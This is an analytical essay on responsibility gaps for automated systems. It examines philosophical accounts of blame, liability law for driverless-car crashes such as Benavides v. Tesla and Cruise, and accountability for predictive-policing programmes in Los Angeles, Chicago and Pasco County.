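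Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be bad. Accounts of his position differ. Da Silva reports that Königs calls gaps a "philosophical mirage" because he thinks reckless or malicious developers and users cause the harms attributed to AI. Champagne reads him as accepting that gaps sometimes exist but denying that they are a problem. Königs could hold a version of both views by doubting that there are many gaps and asking why the few that exist should worry anyone.

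Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry about responsibility gaps. People who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims are less likely to receive compensation. If wrongs repeatedly go unanswered, people may also stop believing that anybody can understand or correct them. The first two concerns are serious, but they are mostly about incentives and money, and the law can provide both without finding anyone morally at fault, as strict liability does (see the next section). The third would remain, but it is a better reason to explain fully what happened than to find a culprit, because blaming the wrong person is unlikely to restore anyone's faith in justice.

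Matthias later stressed who has the power to avoid responsibility. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His complaint in 2004 was different, because the programmer of the Mars rover had a good excuse, whereas someone who ignores the rules has none and gets away with it.

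### Taking responsibility, assigning it or doing without

Some proposals try to fill the gap without claiming that someone was at fault. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand defend taking responsibility for things one did not control. They describe what they call a paradox of control, in which technology gives people more power over their surroundings but also creates risks they can hardly control. Goetze makes the related argument that designers are morally entangled with what their systems do and should respond accordingly.

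In ordinary life, people sometimes take responsibility for harm that wasn't their fault. A woman whose dog bites a neighbour, despite a good fence and years of gentle behaviour, would usually apologise and pay the doctor's bill. If she just said that it wasn't her fault, she would be behaving badly, even though she was right.

But Da Silva notes that David Enoch, who has defended taking responsibility, doesn't think people can choose to accept blame. A chief executive who joined a company after a fatal crash can promise changes, but it is unclear whether she can really apologise for something she had no part in. People who take responsibility can therefore explain what happened, pay compensation and commit to doing better, but they don't become guilty by doing so. This approach also depends on someone being willing to take responsibility.

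Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, would assign responsibility without waiting for volunteers. If nobody seems to be responsible for a harm, it should go primarily to people who meet two conditions:

- they voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that caused the situation to become uncontrolled;
- they expected to benefit personally when they did so.

Gong claims that in theory every responsibility gap contains at least one person who voluntarily gave up control and expected to benefit. The owners of a robotaxi company, for example, chose to replace drivers with software and hoped to profit from it. Holding such people primarily responsible is attractive because it stops them from keeping the gains of a risk while strangers bear the losses. But the rule may apply to too many people. A passenger who hails a robotaxi also gives up control voluntarily and expects a benefit,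 yet it would be odd to hold her primarily responsible if the car hit someone.

The rule fits public bodies less well. A police chief who buys a crime-prediction program may hope for a promotion, but she may just as well expect no personal gain and buy it because she believes it will prevent burglaries. If she chose it carelessly, the fact that she expected no personal gain is a poor excuse.

Danaher, by contrast, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument depends on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients. Some philosophers say she can't have a duty to save both, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Others say the stronger duty cancels the weaker one. Danaher follows Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman in thinking that the unmet duty doesn't disappear.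 Someone who learns that she got a date wrong loses her old belief, but someone who has to give up one of two holidays can go on wanting the one she missed. Moral conflicts are like the choice between holidays, and the doctor may regret her decision for years even if it was the best one available.

Danaher says people deal with tragic choices in three ways. They persuade themselves that no real conflict exists, they hand the decision to somebody else, or they make it themselves and live with it. Handing it to another person only shifts the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare users from disturbing material but can suffer from seeing it themselves. A machine doesn't suffer, so delegating a tragic choice to one may cause less suffering. To get this benefit, people have to accept that nobody will be responsible for the machine's choice.

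Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile. Allocating scarce hospital equipment may be a good candidate, because doctors can suffer badly from having to choose. Driving is a weaker candidate, because designers set a car's priorities beforehand. Part of the tragic choice moves from the driver to them, and they have time to think about it. The argument also covers only deliberate choices between competing obligations, so it doesn't apply when a car kills someone it mistook for a shadow.

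In policing, the relief could be harmful. A commander who finds it painful to order searches on an estate has a reason to order fewer of them or look for another solution. If a program removes that discomfort, she loses that reason, but the residents are still searched.

### A fatal error and a wrongful stop

Suppose a level 4 car hits and kills a man who is carrying a large mirror across the street, because its network classified the reflection of an empty road as the road ahead. The company had tested the car over millions of miles, but no test included anything similar, and nobody had reported such a fault.

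Matthias's argument fits this crash well. The passenger controlled nothing, the engineers could not have found the mistake by reading the network's weights, and the car could not understand that it had a duty to the man. The Tempe crash was different because Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay in braking and had failed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which people do everywhere.

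Blame still depends on foresight. If a tester had warned that reflections confused the car and a manager had ignored her, the manager is to blame for the death. If the company had honestly looked for rare hazards and stopped at a reasonable point, nobody deserves blame, although the company still owes the man's family an explanation and must correct the software. The only gap in the second case is that the family may want someone to blame when nobody deserves it.

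The company can use that excuse only once. After the first death it knows about mirrors, so it can't call the error unforeseeable if another car makes the same mistake a year later. Likewise, if a Waymo car had killed a road worker in a closed lane in November 2026, seven months after Waymo learned of the problem, the company could not have claimed to be surprised.

Suppose an officer stops and searches a young man because a forecast lists his street as high-risk, and she has no other reason to suspect him. The forecast lists any street with more than 100 crime records. His street has 130 because officers searched people there unusually often over several years. Sixty officers made those records, and none made more than five.

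No officer could have kept the street off the list alone, since removing even five records would have left 125. By Jiang and Naumov's definition, there is therefore a responsibility gap among the sixty officers. Responsibility is diffused among the people who acted later, because each of them could have prevented the stop and can say that someone else should have. The analyst could have left out drug finds, which would have brought the total below 100. The commander could have ignored the list, and the officer on the street could have decided not to stop the man.

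Machine learning has very little to do with this. A clerk who counted last year's records by hand would have put the same street on the list. The error was also foreseeable, because researchers had published warnings about feedback loops years before. So Matthias's second premise fails, and the problem of many hands describes the case better. A more complicated program could add to the existing difficulty by hiding which records mattered.

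The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for a culprit was the wrong way to deal with injustices of this kind. Buddeberg (2026) explains in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that Young noticed people can escape individual liability by saying that they didn't know, that they were only working for someone else or that they had no power to change anything. All sixty officers could truthfully make at least one of these claims. In response, Young added a shared responsibility, which falls on everyone whose actions help keep an unjust process going. The officers would then not be guilty of the stop, but they would have a duty to help correct the records.

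When sixty people share a duty, each of them can easily neglect it. Jiang and Naumov show that the order of decisions can matter. In one of their examples, if the right person decides last, knowing everything the others have chosen, she alone is responsible for a bad result. A police force could therefore supplement the shared duty by giving one senior official the final say over which records the program uses and how officers may act on its list. She would need both access to the data and the authority to switch the program off, or her only role would be to take the blame.

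## Who answers for a crash in law

The family of the man with the mirror may never find anyone who deserves blame for his death, but they will still have to pay for a funeral and may have lost an income. Courts and insurers can often help them anyway, because much of accident law doesn't depend on moral guilt.

### Kinds of liability

| Kind | What the other side must prove | Does it need a blameworthy person? |
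|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Usually, but not always |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | No |
| Other strict liability | Something the defendant is responsible for, such as a car, caused the harm | No |
| Criminal liability | A forbidden act and, for serious crimes, a guilty state of mind | Usually |

Negligence comes closest to ordinary blame, but courts compare people with a reasonable person, so a learner driver who tries hard and still drives badly is negligent. If a driverless car crashes, a victim's family has to show that engineers were careless in work they did months earlier, which takes expert witnesses and the company's internal records.

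A product liability claim can succeed even if every engineer was careful, but the family has to show that the design was defective, which raises some of the same questions. Florida uses two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the family must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

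Strict liability can apply even when the car has no defect. Criminal law, by contrast, requires proof of fault, except for minor offences such as speeding, which a driver can commit without meaning to. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but found no basis for charging Uber.

The argument for making even a careful company pay is that it chose to put the cars on the road, earns money from them, and can spread the cost as a pedestrian can't. If a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, kills two people and pays $10 million for each death, the payments come to 10 cents a mile.

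Compensation doesn't meet every need after a crash. A settlement can end a case before anyone explains in public why the car failed to brake. An insurer can pay without apologising, since it did nothing wrong itself. Payment isn't punishment if the company did nothing wrong, and it prevents the next crash only if fixing the software costs less than paying for the deaths. In the best-known American verdict on driving software, the court tried to meet several of these needs at once.

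### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 driver-assistance system, so the person at the wheel was still the driver. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on.

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly because he thought its driving features would help on his 100-mile trip from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April he was a few miles from home, on an unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering.

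The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or engage its emergency brakes. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, but that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and setting off again with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the feature.

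### What each side argued

The family and Angulo did not deny that McGee had driven badly. They argued that Tesla had made such driving more likely. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, they said the car should have had three more features:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
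- a camera to check that he was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. But the software let them switch it on elsewhere, and the manual was available only electronically.

Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator. It argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned him to pay attention. It also said that carmakers are not insurers against the harm reckless drivers cause.

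The claim that no car would have stopped is a strong answer on automatic braking, but a weaker one on geofencing and a driver-facing camera, which were meant to keep McGee from relying on Autopilot there. Tesla said the plaintiffs' experts had never identified a comparable 2019 car with all three features. But General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which had both geofencing and a driver-facing camera, since 2017. A plaintiff doesn't need every proposed improvement to be feasible if one of them would probably have prevented the crash.

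It is hard to say whether McGee would have crashed without Autopilot. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and the plaintiffs' own expert conceded that he might have. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury should decide whether Autopilot was a cause of the crash. She explained that Florida law allows an injury to have several causes, as long as each was substantial. She dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because no evidence showed that Benavides or Angulo had relied on anything Tesla said. A pedestrian can therefore be hurt because a driver believed misleading advertising and still have no claim over the advertising.

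### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Total compensation was about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

McGee's share came to about $86 million, but he was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. They could not collect his share from Tesla, so they bore whatever part of it his settlement did not cover.

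The split would have mattered even more if McGee had been the one hurt, because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. The same defect can therefore cost a carmaker $43 million or nothing, depending on whether it injures a bystander or the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver.

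The trial also made public information that a settlement might have kept private. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Tesla had also failed to hand over some of the crash data when the plaintiffs first asked for it, which the company called a mistake. According to The Spokesman-Review, Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the resulting costs.

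### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

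The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the compensation. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car cases the maker must have shown a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages partly because the NTSB had urged Tesla, after an earlier fatal crash, to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which Tesla could have done but didn't.

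Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages for another Autopilot crash because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom said that her case had evidence the *Banner* court lacked, about what Tesla knew and what it and other carmakers could have done. Tesla says most of that evidence was discredited at trial. If the appeals court thinks the two cases are alike, it could overturn the $200 million in punitive damages and leave the $43 million in compensatory damages in place.

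The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more simply that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, because McGee's carelessness that evening doesn't determine how recklessly Tesla behaved in the years before.

The court could also reduce the award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation, so the cap depends on which compensation figure is used. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would not reduce the award. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million. Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that the cap should be based on Tesla's share. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to its share of the compensation, or about $43 million.

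The legal argument reflects a deeper dispute about how to prevent crashes. The Chamber of Commerce warns that a company punished for leaving out extra features will stop offering the original one. The warning has some merit, because if a driver-assistance feature saves a hundred people but kills five by making drivers complacent, the maker may have to pay for the five deaths and gets no credit in court for the hundred lives saved. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability rewards companies for making safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

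The lawyers have the better case on these facts, at least about geofencing. Tesla could have limited Autopilot to the highways it was meant for, which would have blocked it on Card Sound Road. The Chamber is more persuasive about automatic braking, since a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

### When there is no driver to blame

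A level 4 car has no driver to whom a jury could give two-thirds of the responsibility. Other people on the road can still share responsibility, as they did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

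The human driver fled, and Cruise's car had little time to avoid the first impact. The dragging seems more avoidable, because a person at the wheel would probably have known that someone might be under the car.

Most of Cruise's legal trouble came from what it told officials. California's DMV said that Cruise had not shown it the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise insisted that it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise's staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but connection problems disrupted some of the showings and nobody pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to NHTSA.

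The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

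Cruise was fined for false and incomplete reports, not for how its car drove. Prosecutors could prove what Cruise left out of a report much more easily than they could have proved that an engineer was criminally careless about what the car should do after a collision. Punishing false reports also helps safety, because regulators can't order a fix for a fault they don't know about. But the suspension did more than the fines to keep Cruise's cars away from pedestrians.

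Minor violations raised a similar problem. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, under rules set out in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

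The DMV then investigates, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem, The Washington Times (2026) reports. These penalties suit a fleet better than a traffic fine, because a $200 ticket that makes a human driver more careful is too small to matter to a robotaxi company. Losing access to some roads can be expensive. The notices also put violations on record before anyone gets hurt, but they don't compensate anyone.

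An injured person's compensation still depends mainly on the law of the state where the crash happened. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own design rules for automated cars while preserving people's right to sue, but the Senate never passed it. Later versions have been introduced in Congress, including one in 2026.

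### Three European designs

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the injured person can claim from its insurer without proving that anyone was negligent or that the car had a defect. The insurer pays less if the injured person was partly to blame. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault.

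Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must obtain authorisation for a self-driving car and answer to the state for how it drives. A person in the driving seat who may have to take over is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity doesn't cover duties such as insuring the car, and it ends if the person ignores a request to take over for too long.

The 2024 Act also covers two problems from the American cases. The companies concerned commit a crime if they withhold safety information, and it is also a crime to market driver assistance in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself. Government inspectors will investigate incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. These investigations are needed because an insurer that pays quickly has less need to find out what went wrong.

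The government plans to have the full rules in place in late 2027, but passengers in London have been able to book rides through Uber in cars driven by software from the British company Wayve since 3 September 2026. A licensed safety driver sits at the wheel. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) doubts that the 2018 Act covers these rides, because a car counts as driving itself only if nobody controls it or needs to monitor it.

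If the Act doesn't cover these taxis, a cyclist hit by one has to show that the safety driver was negligent or that the software was defective. If the car swerved too suddenly for anyone to react, only the software claim is left, and it is harder to prove. The safety driver may reduce the chance of a crash but also make it harder for a victim to get compensation.

Germany had less to change because the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, has long been strictly liable for injuries it causes on the road. The injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a landslide. A software fault does not qualify. For crashes that automated driving causes, lawmakers doubled the usual limit on this liability for deaths and injuries, from €5 million to €10 million per accident. Under the 2021 law on autonomous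 driving, a human technical supervisor must be able to shut the car down remotely, and the keeper must insure that person too.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, and it can make a manufacturer liable for a defect introduced by a later update. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

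The directive would have changed the result on Card Sound Road if a court had found the car defective. Under it, another person's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. Tesla would have owed the plaintiffs full compensation, and it would have been up to Tesla to seek McGee's share from him.

### Who pays for the mirror crash

Suppose the company in the mirror crash had tested its car with reasonable care.

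| Law | Who pays the family | What the family must show | Who could be left with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 Act | The car's insurer | The car caused the death while driving itself | The insurer |
| Germany, keeper's liability | The keeper's insurer, up to €10 million | The car caused the death | The insurer |
| EU directive | The manufacturer | A defect caused the death, with help from presumptions | The family, if the manufacturer has a defence |
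| Florida product liability | The manufacturer | A defect caused the death | The family, if they can't prove it |

The table assumes that Britain has authorised the car as self-driving. The British and German insurers would pay even though nobody was careless. To recover the money from the manufacturer, they would have to prove a defect or negligence. If they failed, they would pass the cost on to fleet owners through premiums. A robotaxi company that builds, owns and insures its own cars would pay under any of the rules.

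Under the directive, the family would probably have little trouble showing a defect, since people are entitled to expect that a car won't drive into a man carrying a mirror. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Even obscure research counts as available knowledge, so one published experiment on mirrors and car sensors might defeat this defence. Member states can remove the defence for some kinds of product.

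In Florida, the family's chances would depend heavily on which test for a design defect the court applied. Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury would very likely agree that an ordinary consumer expects better of a driverless car. The risk-utility test would be harder for the family, because they would need an expert to describe a reasonable alternative design for a hazard that no engineer had considered.

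The family in Germany would not have to choose between the two kinds of claim, because the directive leaves the keeper's liability in place. They could accept the insurer's payment and let the insurer pursue the manufacturer. An insurer that has paid for several similar crashes is also better placed than one family to notice that the same software fault caused them all.

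## Who answers for a police prediction

Someone hit by a driverless car knows what hit them, and a lawyer can find out which company to sue. But when an officer searches a young man because a forecast listed his street, he may know only that she went through his pockets and found nothing. He has no hospital bill for an insurer to pay. He most needs an explanation and some reason to think it won't happen again next week.

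In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. A police chief who publishes an annual report isn't accountable in this sense if nobody can question her about it, or if she can ignore the questions without consequences.

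### Following one stop

The sixty officers whose records put the man's street on the list are a problem of many hands. Five other parties also had a part in the stop:

| Actor | Who can question it | What it should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The police force that buys the program | How the program ranks streets |
| Analyst | The commander | Which records put this street on the list |
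| Commander | The police chief | Why she sent a patrol there |
| Officer | A court or complaints body | Why she stopped this man |
| City | Voters, courts and any oversight board | Why it bought the program and what it has achieved |

The man can complain about the officer, sue the city or vote against its mayor. The vendor, the analyst and the commander answer mainly to people inside the police, so he will probably learn what they did only if the officer or the city tells him.

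Someone the police have put on a list may not know to ask about it. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined a database of 637 people whom the police had labelled "chronic offenders". It found only one misconduct complaint that appeared to arise from someone's being listed. Four of the eight police areas the inspectors visited sent no letter telling people they were on the list, so the low number of complaints may not mean that few people minded.

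Someone who asks about a prediction may find that the method is secret. KQED reports that a court had to order the New York police to produce records about their predictive tools. Sometimes the police don't have the model themselves. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, when Chicago's police decided in August 2019 to shut down their list, the university that built the model had still not handed it over.

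The officer can also give a different reason for the stop. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a traffic stop is lawful if the officer had grounds to believe the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. A court can then consider whether a tail light was broken without ever examining the forecast.

### Stops that hide the forecast

Some American police deliberately hide an algorithm's role in a traffic stop. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) describe a network of cameras that records licence plates and an algorithm that flags unusual routes. Border Patrol agents pass tips to local police, who find a traffic violation and pull the driver over. Officers call these "wall stops" because they wall off the real reason for the stop. Former officials said Border Patrol had proposed dropping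 charges to avoid revealing details of its plate readers.

In 2022, Texas sheriff's deputies stopped Alek Schott after he drove from Houston to a town nearer the border for a business meeting and stayed overnight. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. He learned through a lawsuit that they had acted on a tip. The deputy who stopped him, Joel Babb, testified that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". Babb had deleted the group chat in which he and federal agents exchanged tips, but Schott's lawyers recovered some messages. The case was still pending in November 2025.

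In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed Border Patrol units, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, that also use financial data. That May, an analyst on one team had reviewed Kyle Olson's criminal history and what the analyst called "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The analyst told the Montana Highway Patrol, and a sergeant stopped Olson, officially for an obstructed licence plate. Police found marijuana products in the car and charged Olson with driving under the influence and, later, possession with intent to distribute.

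Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that the agency would not say what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. 404 Media identified teams near Spokane and Laredo, but the agency, which has 20 sectors, declined to say whether there are more. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the agency's spokesperson said that disclosing such details could compromise operations and put agents at risk.

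In a radio interview transcribed in WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Mary Louise Kelly raised the obvious defence that the prediction worked. The 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox called this fair, but pointed to an innocent driver in Texas. One successful search is weak evidence for a method without a count of the unsuccessful ones. Babb was recorded as saying "nine times out of 10, this is what happens" after finding nothing in Schott's car. A former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned the patterns. An outsider can't tell which figure is more accurate. The agency could publish totals of tips, stops and finds without revealing how it selects people.

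A government document disclosed Olson's tip in his criminal case. A driver who has nothing illegal in his car and goes home after an hour has no criminal case, so he gets no such document unless he can afford to sue or finds someone to represent him. So the people with the best grounds for complaint are the least likely to find out what happened.

### What inspectors found in Los Angeles and Chicago

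Inspectors who work for the city can see records that a lawyer or journalist might spend years trying to get. The Los Angeles inspector general looked at PredPol and at Operation LASER, a programme that began in 2011 and targeted places and people.

LASER's original points system gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun and any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. A gang member on probation with a handgun arrest and four such contacts would have 19 points. The 12 people with the most points in each police area were supposed to go on that area's list.

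In practice, 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points, apparently because some areas chose names on the recommendation of officers. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recent arrest for a violent crime. Bulletins about listed people were supposed to warn officers that a listing was not grounds for a stop, but only nine of the 16 areas that supplied bulletins had used the approved format. One area's bulletins instructed officers to stop the person or to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", which reverses the order the law requires.

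The inspectors read all 2,250 entries in the log of what happened to these people, and for about half they could not tell whether the programme had caused the event. The patrol records were also unreliable. Up to a third of the police-car hours recorded in LASER's target zones in 2018 seem to have come from cars parked at police buildings there. For PredPol, one tracking system recorded 9 hours of patrol in Harbor Area and another recorded 373. The inspectors therefore could not establish whether either programme reduced crime.

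The inspectors lacked a reliable record of what officers had done, and PredPol's published algorithm could not provide one. A police force can keep such a record whatever its vendor's contract says. The records the inspectors did have suggested that the programme led to little police contact for most listed people, and that about three-quarters of visits to PredPol's boxes lasted under a minute. The harm to most people may have been small, but the records were too poor to identify the exceptions.

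In April 2019 the city's civilian Police Commission questioned police leaders about these programmes, and the next day they decided to end LASER. A spokesman said the data had been inconsistent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). This process was close to what Bovens describes, since it included an explanation, questions and a consequence. But the police had already stopped issuing the lists of offenders the previous August, and the public didn't find out for seven months.

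PredPol ended differently. Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore dropped it in April 2020 and said the reason was cost rather than criticism of the program. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A year earlier, the inspector general had reported that the company was supplying the software free. Cost may well have been the real reason, but giving that reason let the police drop the program without saying whether it had worked.

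Chicago's inspector general published its findings in January 2020, more than two months after the police had shut down their list. The county sheriff's office had access to the risk scores under a 2015 agreement, and prosecutors and the mayor's office received some scores too, although senior police staff had told the inspectors that no outside agency could see them. Nobody had given the outside agencies guidelines for using the scores. The data also had obvious errors, such as crimes dated after a person's death.

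Even a late review had some use, because scores remain on file after a programme ends. A prosecutor could still read one in an old arrest report. The inspector general recommended that the police delete scores from their databases and prevent outside agencies from seeing them, but it could not require either step. It also could not compensate someone whom police had treated more harshly because of a score.

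### A lawsuit in Pasco County

Residents of Pasco County, Florida, had to go to court over the "intelligence-led policing" program that their sheriff, Chris Nocco, introduced in 2011. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented four residents, says that his office scored people and chose 100 "prolific offenders", many of them teenagers. People gained points for arrests, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges, and for appearing in five or more police reports, even as a victim or witness. The office didn't tell people they were on the list and gave them no way to challenge it.

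Deputies then repeatedly visited listed people at home. McGrory and Bedi (2020), in *Targeted*, found that the programme had drawn in almost 1,000 people in five years. One former deputy said the instruction was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". Robert Jones, whose teenage son was on the list, received citations for tall grass. According to his lawyers, deputies never told him about the hearing and then arrested him for missing it. Deputies arrested him at least five times, and every charge was dropped.

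The sheriff's office defended the programme by pointing to a fall in property crime. The Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation* reports that property crime had fallen at similar rates across the area's eight largest police agencies, while violent crime had risen only in the sheriff's jurisdiction. The office replied that many of its neighbours used similar methods. If so, the neighbours' figures are a poor comparison, but the fall in Pasco still isn't evidence that the programme worked.

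Jones and three others sued, and the case settled in December 2024, just before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the residents' law firm, reports that the sheriff's office agreed its visits had violated three constitutional protections. The visits had gone beyond the ordinary right to knock on someone's door, interfered with family relationships and infringed liberty without due process. The office promised never to resume the programme, and the federal court can enforce that promise.

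The sheriff's public statement reads very differently. FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* prints it in full. It calls the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and says the office "will never apologize for keeping our community safe". A sheriffs' risk fund paid the $105,000, and out of almost 1,000 people, only the four plaintiffs received a share. FlaglerLive's *Pasco Sheriff Ordered to Pay Legal Fees After Suppressing Public Records* (2025) reports that an appeals court found in May 2025 that the office had also improperly withheld public records about the programme.

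The lawsuit still achieved more for people on the list than either inspector general did, because it produced a promise that a judge can enforce even if the sheriff disagrees with it. But the promise came 13 years after the programme began, and it depended on a newspaper investigation and lawyers willing to spend three years on the case.

### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or movements. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime, which would include a fingerprint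 at the scene but not a risk score.

Crime maps mostly fall outside the ban because they don't assess individuals. The ban also allows police to predict who will become a victim, so Chicago's first list might have been legal, although detectives apparently used it to look for suspects. Because of the word "solely", the ban may also not cover a system that combines a profile with other relevant evidence about a person.

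Many systems that the ban doesn't cover count as "high-risk". Their makers must document them, test their data for bias and design them so that a person can oversee them. Police forces must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a postponement agreed that year moved the start to December 2027. Police will also register their systems in a part of the EU's database that regulators can examine but the public can't see, so it won't help people find out which program their police force uses.

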